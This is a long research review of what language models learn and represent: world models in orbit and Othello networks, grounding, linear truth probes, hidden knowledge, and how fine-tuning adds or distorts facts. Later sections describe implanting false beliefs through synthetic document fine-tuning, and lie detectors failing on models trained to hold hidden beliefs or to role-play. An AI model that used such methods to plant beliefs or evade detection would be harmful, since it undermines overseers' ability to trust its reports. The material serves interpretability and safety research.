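$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is an exact match).

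Their test relies on how a learner generalises from a few examples. A network that had organised orbits by mass, distance and velocity should need very little help to predict forces, since force is a simple function of these. So they fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also fine-tuned it on force strengths from thousands of other systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. For five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, all nonsense. One was

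$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simpler predictor the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law, so the test can be passed.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the orbit study's division of each axis of space into 7,000 bins, with each bin made a token. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out unrelated, and even after training they gave only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. With the last 100 positions as input, their network still settled on Kepler's solution. They could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they cut the input to the last two positions, the $R^2$ rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for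 the ellipse.

The network with the longer input also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. In this set-up, choosing the model with the lowest prediction error therefore means choosing the one that fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, over the one that computes a force, as Newton did. The training doesn't reward learning the cause when a description of the pattern predicts as well or better.

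Othello shows a milder version of this. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned game-trained networks to write out the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to do their training task. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT edits, which showed that a network uses its board to predict moves. The fine-tuning test measures whether a network will use its board for a new task, and a network can fail that test even when it still contains the information.

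The orbit models learned only from positions. A language model also trains on physics textbooks, so it can state the inverse-square law that people have already worked out. The orbit results are evidence about how models learn regularities that nobody has written down.

### Ratings of sights, sounds and movements

Psychologists have long asked people to rate words by, for example, how strongly they associate a thing with hearing or with moving the hands. Researchers now ask language models the same questions. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes the usual method, which is to adapt the instructions written for human participants, ask the model for a number, for example between 0 and 5, and compare its answers with people's.

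In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's on a large scale. Models agreed best with people on features that don't involve the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Agreement was lower on sensory features and lowest on features related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings. This is consistent with missing sensory input causing the lower agreement, although models with and without image training usually differ in other ways too.

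How much this gap matters depends on its cause. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also reports a later study by Wu and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. A few thousand ratings don't give a model a sense of smell, so either the text already contained much of the information and the model needed help to bring it out, or the fine-tuning taught it how people use the scale. Either way, the missing sense looks less important than the first results suggested.

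People also learn some concepts from language alone, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a response to the Xu study. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes, as a practical standard, that if researchers can't measure a difference between a text-only model's concepts and a grounded model's, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters for the question at hand. By that standard, grounding matters for ratings of movement, and much less for ratings of pleasantness.

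### Links between words and images

Adding images to a model's training helps only if the network connects them with its words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed such connections forming. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the two tokens for "book" started out no more alike than any other pair.

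After a note that a child had asked for a new book, the spoken line might run "I love this", and the researchers measured the probability of the spoken token "book". They then swapped the book in the note for a toy or some other object. For a word $v$, the gain from the right scene is the average of

$$\ln \frac{P(v \mid \text{scene with } v)}{P(v \mid \text{scene with something else})}$$

Across 100 common nouns, this gain became positive in transformers during training, and word co-occurrence explained only part of it. The link between object and word depended mainly on attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and these carried it from the object in the scene to the point where the network predicts the next word. The LSTM, an older type of network, formed no such link.

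The notes are also text, written by a transcriber, so this first experiment connects one vocabulary with another. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the notes with photographs processed by a vision network that had never trained on text. That comes closer to sensorimotor grounding, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question of what the image is about.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* covers experiments by Schnaus and colleagues that matched networks trained separately on text and on images without using ready-made pairs of words and pictures. Researchers usually find the match with such pairs, which has drawn an objection. Schnaus and colleagues compared only the similarities within each network. If "cat" is near "dog" and far from "truck" among the words, then the group of pictures with the same pattern of neighbours is probably the cats. With ten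 categories they could try every possible matching, and in the best cases all ten were correct. A larger version correctly sorted 51% of the images in a standard ten-category collection, where guessing would give 10%.

This weakens the objection, at least for a handful of familiar and very different categories. A learner with a library and a box of unlabelled photographs could begin to work out which words go with which pictures. But the two networks may match simply because people on one planet, with the same kind of eyes and interests, wrote the texts and took the photographs. The match therefore doesn't show that both networks have found the structure of reality itself, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects that reading.

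### What text leaves out

Text is a good source for a fact if many people state it or if it affects much of what they write. Examples include capital cities, family relations and the rough positions of places on a map. Text is a poor source for things people seldom mention because any reader can see or feel them, such as how tightly to hold an egg. It also does little to reveal a cause that nobody has described if a model can predict the words from a simpler pattern.

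Lacking a sense impairs a model's answers to general questions less than one might expect. Li and colleagues cite work by Abdou and others on BERT, an early language model trained only on text, whose activations for colours had a geometry that matched a standard three-dimensional colour space. Such a model can correctly place orange between red and yellow, as a person blind from birth can. Any difference here lies in how the model holds the concept, not in whether its answer is right. The Xu results suggest that models' answers gradually get worse as questions move towards touch and movement, about which less has been written.

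The missing sense does lower accuracy on questions about a particular thing. Neither the blind person nor the text-only model can tell which of two paint samples is orange, however much they have read about colour. The model also can't tell whether the milk in a certain fridge has gone off. More text of the same general kind won't help, because it doesn't contain the answer.

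## Do models represent truth separately from what they say?

A model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may still represent Canberra as the capital internally. Probes like those researchers used to find the board state in Othello-GPT could reveal this for a single fact. Researchers have also used probes to look for a signal of whether a statement is true, whatever its subject.

### Finding a truth direction

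As a network reads a statement, each layer produces a vector for every token. Researchers collect these vectors at one layer, usually at the statement's last token, for many statements that they have labelled true or false. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if it also separates true from false statements on new subjects. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation vector of the false statements from the average for the true statements.

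To test whether the network uses this direction, researchers steer it by adding a multiple of $\theta$ to its activations, much as they edited Othello-GPT's board. If a model that would have called "The city of Chicago is in Canada" false then calls it true, the direction can influence its answers.

People supply the labels, so a probe may learn people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and one "no". It subtracts each group's average, to remove the effect of the words "yes" and "no" themselves, and then looks for a direction that minimises

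$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" statements are true. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both statements 0.5. The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their method on that model did not fall. Most of the other models weren't misled in the first place.

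However, any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair gives a loss of zero, including "what most people would say" and "what a conspiracy theorist would say". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference, between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised a similar objection in 2023 to probes trained with labels. They found that probes built by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training examples. A probe that detects how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated will be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions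 in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in a network's early layers, where probes trained on statements without negation got negated ones backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed this objection using Llama-2 models and simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Negated statements separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was −0.89, so a probe that detected likely text would have failed badly. They also replaced the activations for a false statement with those for a true one, one position at a time. Whether the model labelled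 the statement true or false depended heavily on the activations at the end of the statement, including those at the full stop, where the model seems to summarise the statement.

The directions became more general in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those with "smaller", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked whether wording alone could explain the probes' success. A classifier trained only on the words of the number comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, no better than guessing, whereas probes trained on the activations for those comparisons scored 0.97. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so the probes' success is good evidence for a signal common to both.

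### Why predicting text would favour such a signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, suggests that pretraining rewards a network for tracking whether statements are true, even though it is never trained to label them. This is because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a network that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

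As evidence, they use a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or not. About 2% of events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In "The companies did not merge", the merger is "certain-false", though the sentence may be true. So the count shows that denials cluster within articles, which supports the hypothesis less than it first appears to.

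Their toy model shows how a truth signal could arise if falsehoods do cluster. Each training sequence has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A network that checks the first pair can be nearly certain after "France, Paris" and spread its bets after "France, Rome". With a very large number of possible attributes, the check lowers the loss on the second attribute by

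$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 nats if half the sequences are correct and 0.06 if 99% are.

A single layer can distinguish true pairs from false ones. In a simplified version, reading "France" adds "Paris" and subtracts "France" from a running total, while reading "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris", so the terms cancel. Reading "Rome" adds "Italy" and subtracts "Rome", so "France, Rome" leaves four terms that don't cancel, and the total is a longer vector. The network then rescales its vectors to a standard length. This magnifies the prediction for the next attribute after a true pair, because the vector contains little else, whereas the leftover terms dilute the prediction after a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the rescaling also lets a linear probe distinguish true pairs from false ones.

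A one-layer network trained on 512 subjects, with 99% of the sequences correct, learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and at that point it confidently predicted the correct second attribute even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the network became less confident after false pairs. The order makes sense, since a network has to memorise facts before it can compare a statement with them. The direction still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were correct, but not when all of them were.

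The researchers then trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, and saw the same two phases. They also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about four and a half times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Steering the model's activations towards those of the average true statement tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. Llama-3-8B therefore behaves as the hypothesis predicts, though it may compute its truth signal quite differently from the toy network.

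### Style and memory

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed the "persona hypothesis" to explain how models separate true statements from false ones. It holds that models learn to group writers who share features. An encyclopaedia and a scientific journal might fall into one group, and several conspiracy forums into another. A model that recognises a writer's group can then predict how truthful that writer will be on other subjects.

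Both hypotheses depend on truthful and untruthful statements clustering, but they differ about how a model tells the two apart. On the persona account, it can use vocabulary, tone and format. The toy model has no such cues and compares statements with what it has memorised. Style can't explain the result on city statements, because "The city of Chicago is in Canada" has the same style as "The city of Toronto is in Canada". But comparison with memory works only for facts that a network has memorised. When a network reads an unfamiliar claim about a drug, the style of a medical journal may be one of the few cues available, and the network could mistake a fabricated claim in that style for a true one. Large models probably use both style and memory.

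Role-play shows how hard it is in practice to separate what a model represents as true from what it says. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. A probe that does well only when the answers come from different characters may be detecting the character rather than the falsehood.

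However, models may represent what is true separately from what a character would endorse. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared claims that people in some past era believed with claims they would have rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, although the paper warns that its truth probe could be tracking coherence or likelihood.

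### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Most probes can only classify statements as true or false. But a model may have no information about some statements, such as those about a town its training texts never mentioned. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third class, "neither", and argue that earlier probes rest on three mistaken assumptions.

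One assumption behind common probes is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. Another is that a researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would be labeled false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for judging it. The last assumption is that the truth signal appears at the end of the statement. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged before the word "Latvia", yet when researchers applied common probes to earlier tokens, the probes classified words such as "the" and "of" with high confidence.

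Researchers tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, covering cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements in the third class used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes, which separate only true from false, often confidently classified these statements as one or the other, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. A new probe, which uses every token and has a separate direction for each class, did better and transferred better to other subjects. Steering along its "true" direction also had a larger specific effect on the correct continuation than steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised measure).

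These results are a good reason to distrust a two-way probe when it confidently classifies an obscure statement as true or false, but two broader conclusions need more care. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, but part of this follows from adding a third class. Each direction separates one class from both of the others, so the two directions usually won't be exact opposites if the third class forms its own cluster. A probe for "neither" might also detect odd-looking names like "Staakess" rather than a lack of information, which is why the researchers call for tests with natural examples.

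*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also counts against a single truth direction. It reports several directions at right angles to one another that each separate true from false statements across many subjects, and others that work for one subject but drop towards chance elsewhere.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

If a model's activations contain information that is missing from its answers, a probe should sometimes pick out the correct answer when the model gets the question wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call such information hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden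 knowledge of a fact if the probe's share is reliably larger than the best share from the outputs.

Researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
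|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" didn't appear in any of the 1,000 samples.

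Across all questions, the probe's share was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The gain was modest because a probe can't choose an answer that the model never produces.

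The probe may have supplied some of the knowledge, but at least some must have been in the activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions of the same four kinds, so it might have learned that a product's name often contains its maker's, which would be enough to put both Volvo answers on top. But the probe also did better on spouses and authors, where that rule is little help, and it did so in every combination of model and question type. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models remains open.

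### What post-training does to the signal

Developers change a model's answers a good deal after pretraining, but its truth direction may change little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the finished chat models. Each model's truth direction was very similar in all three versions. A probe trained on the base Llama model did about as well on the chat model's activations as one trained on the chat model itself. On statements about cities, the two scored 95.9% and 94.7%. Across six sets of statements, the base model's direction was also about as good as the chat model's own at switching the chat model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

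Post-training doesn't preserve every direction in this way. When Du and colleagues added the chat model's own refusal direction, the model refused every request in a harmless set. When they added the base model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8% of them. They also found that post-training leaves facts stored in nearly the same places but adds new ways of representing them. They conclude that models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones mostly in pretraining.

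The truth direction survives ordinary post-training, at least for simple statements in these models, but its separation from what the model says is less certain. Du and colleagues took their activations from the last token of a prompt that leads the model to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at that position can directly encode the word the model is about to write. The stable direction may therefore partly represent that the next word is "TRUE". The study also used statements that base and chat models would usually judge alike, so it could not show whether post-training had switched any particular claim from true to false, or the reverse, in the model's representation. Researchers can examine that with implanted facts.

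### Truth, or what the texts treat as true?

In the toy model, the "true" attribute of a subject is defined as the one that is frequent in the training data. If most of the texts gave Sydney as Australia's capital, the network would store "Sydney", detect a mismatch with "Canberra" and mark the true statement as false. Its signal would mark agreement with the majority, though it would still differ from the network's output in some contexts, such as after a run of false statements.

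Real text contains evidence about a country's capital besides how often writers name each city. Writers also mention that Parliament sits in Canberra and that ambassadors live there, and a large network might use these facts to store the right city even if most writers name the wrong one. The experiments here mostly can't show whether the truth direction follows such evidence or the more common claim. Their statements are about cities, numbers and translations, which nearly all writers get right, so a probe for truth and a probe for what writers accept would give the same results.

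*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states that to find out what a probe measures, researchers need cases where the things it might be measuring differ. In its example, a probe trained only on cases where the true answer matched the answer prescribed by the instructions can fail when the two differ, even though the activations still contain the truth and a probe trained on mixed cases can recover it. By this standard, researchers have done well at separating truth from wording and from likely text, and less well at separating it from a character's beliefs. They have barely begun to separate it from widespread belief.

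Reading what a model has stored is unreliable when the model has learned to say something else. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had checked in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were merely prompted to lie. The evidence best supports the view that models carry a usable signal of whether a statement agrees with their training texts, and that this signal can differ from their answers. The signal will usually match the truth where those texts are right, but there is no good evidence yet that it corrects errors that most of them share.

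## Can post-training teach a model new facts, and does it teach falsehoods as easily?

Suppose a base model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Fine-tuning it on the right answer will probably change its answer to "Canberra". Developers would also want to know what else the training changed, and whether it could have taught the model "Melbourne" just as easily.

### Learning facts or learning to guess

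In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't already know may teach it to make things up. The people who write the examples usually can't see what the model has stored. They might pair the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer, "Hubbard County". A model with no information about Benedict can memorise the pair, but it can also learn to name a plausible county whenever someone asks where a small town is, which lowers the loss on every example of this kind. If none of the examples answers "I don't know", training also pushes the probability of that answer towards zero. By the same reasoning, training a model to answer "I don't know" about things it has stored would teach it to withhold answers it knows.

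Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first checked which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, and "highly known" if the most probable answer was right all ten times. Unknown facts made up 36% of the questions and highly known facts 24%, with the rest in between.

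They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size containing different proportions of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when performance was best, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to the test questions had become worse. A simple formula fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

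$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model had learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When the training set contained only highly known facts, accuracy on the same test facts was still 98.4% after 50 passes.

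Later researchers have confirmed the effect, including in more ordinary instruction data (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026), but they disagree about its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with open Qwen and Llama models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In one Qwen model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed level when they left the new facts out.

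Schulman's explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering regardless of what it has stored. The network may instead run out of room, or new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that combined real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its score on real places by 39 points, but learning coded ones never lowered it by more than 4 points, however many there were. A general habit of guessing or a shortage of room should have lowered the score by similar amounts in both cases.

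Their account of the interference treats the network's memory as a store that links a vector $k$ for each place to an output direction $u$ for its country. When the model learns that a new place $j$ is in country $a$, the score of any country $y$ for an old place $h$ changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places' vectors are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece, because the network represents the two names in similar ways. The vector for a code is less like Milan's, so it pushes less. Names that were part code and part real gave intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the losses at four increasing levels of similarity were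 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

Most of the damage is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

These experiments make a strong case for interference, but they don't refute Schulman, whose argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. A model could still answer correctly that Milan is in Italy and yet have learned to invent a county for every village it has never encountered. It might also learn to guess about codes without guessing about real names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions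 a 2024 analysis that is more directly relevant. It found that fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses in the training examples that had been unfamiliar to them. Fine-tuning probably has both effects, damaging some of what a model already knows through interference and shaping, through imitation, how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

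These tests all asked models to produce an answer, but a model may be able to confirm an answer it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the two abilities separately. They wrote 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The training data contained only these statements. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the correct one and reject a false one.

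The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For part of the training, they judged proposed answers well above chance but almost never produced the right one themselves. More training usually closed this gap, though never in Phi-4 Mini, a small model. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed. Verification probably comes first because it requires only a choice between "yes" and "no", for which a weak association may be enough, whereas generation requires every token of an unfamiliar name in the right order. The gap fits the earlier evidence that probes can identify correct answers that a model never gives.

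Davidson and colleagues then trained the same models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the cures collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and settled at a higher level. So a model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold some of the information. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning in their own experiments may likewise have damaged the model's recall of a fact without erasing it.

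In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify an answer, they often accepted both the old one and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both can be reasonable, because no training sentence said that the old answer was now wrong, and a disease can have two cures. But it is an error for facts that allow only one answer, such as which song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. Models in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families made errors of this kind. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than to reject a random song from the top ten.

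The gap between recalling a fact and recognising it can be large enough to change how people should use a model. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score about half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores, one of them correct, and the model's two judgements are independent, it will accept only the correct score in $0.80 \times 0.88 = 70\%$ of cases and only the wrong one in $0.20 \times 0.12 = 2.4\%$. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither. More reasoning before the answer didn't close the gap between recall and recognition.

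### Training on what a model already holds

If models can recognise more facts than they state, developers might use that recognition to choose training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of about 7 billion parameters, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The researchers compared training on "gold" documents, written by people and mostly taken from Wikipedia, with training on the models' own writing. They split each text into single claims and kept either those that the gold document supported or those that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. They also matched the number of claims across the conditions, since shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

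After fine-tuning, they checked what the models wrote about new subjects. For Mistral 7B, the percentages of claims that the gold documents supported were:

| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Gold documents | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Gold documents, filtered by the probe | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Model's own text, filtered by gold documents | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
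| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The text filtered by the probe contained more errors than the text checked against documents, but training on it usually produced the more accurate model. In one case the two filters tied, and in another, training on gold documents lowered Llama-2's accuracy on plots from 47.4% to 25.8%. Schulman's argument would predict this pattern, because training on a correct but unfamiliar claim teaches the model to make claims beyond the knowledge it has stored. Consistent with that argument, the probe's advantage was generally greatest on subjects that people rarely write about.

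Some of the improvement came from saying less. Mistral's biographies fell from 63 claims each to about 10, and it declined to write 29% of them, up from 1%. The other fine-tuned versions were similarly brief, so brevity can't explain the differences between them. The probe also relied partly on outside information, because Newman and colleagues had trained it on claims about other subjects that they had labelled using gold documents.

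This method makes a model more reliable without giving it new facts, and it is unlikely to correct a firmly learned mistake. If the model has stored Sydney as Australia's capital, it will write "Sydney", the probe may well classify that answer as true, and fine-tuning will then reinforce the error.

### Implanted facts

Developers can change what a model has stored by using training that is closer to pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, on 24 false claims. For each claim, a language model expanded a long description of a world where the claim is true into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a finished chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text. The false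 documents came to about 20 million tokens per claim, whereas the experiments on unknown facts used a single question and answer per fact. The model typically began to respond as if a claim were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

A model repeating a claim is weak evidence that it treats the claim as true, so Slocum and colleagues used three measures of what they call belief depth. One claim they tested was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

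- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. They asked for software to control a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
- To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
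- They tested internal resemblance with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, by checking whether it classified the implanted claim as true.

Models given the claim only in a prompt used it widely but often stopped using it when challenged. Editing particular weights did badly on nearly everything. Training on documents did well on all three measures for most claims. The probe classified many implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for longer made almost no difference. One of its responses included the common advice of 350°F but still gave 450°F as the answer.

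Some claims held up better than others. Slocum and colleagues sorted them by how plausible the model should have found them beforehand. They also ran a stricter internal test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all of them |
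| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

Detection alone doesn't show that a model rejects a claim, since the stricter probe may have partly picked up on the synthetic documents' tendency to present things as surprising. The behaviour of the model trained on the gravity claim is better evidence. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with generation and verification, the model's apparent belief depended on how the researchers asked.

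The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. Attributing the claims to respected institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. Training on paraphrases of a single description was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the claim much more widely after training on many different kinds of document.

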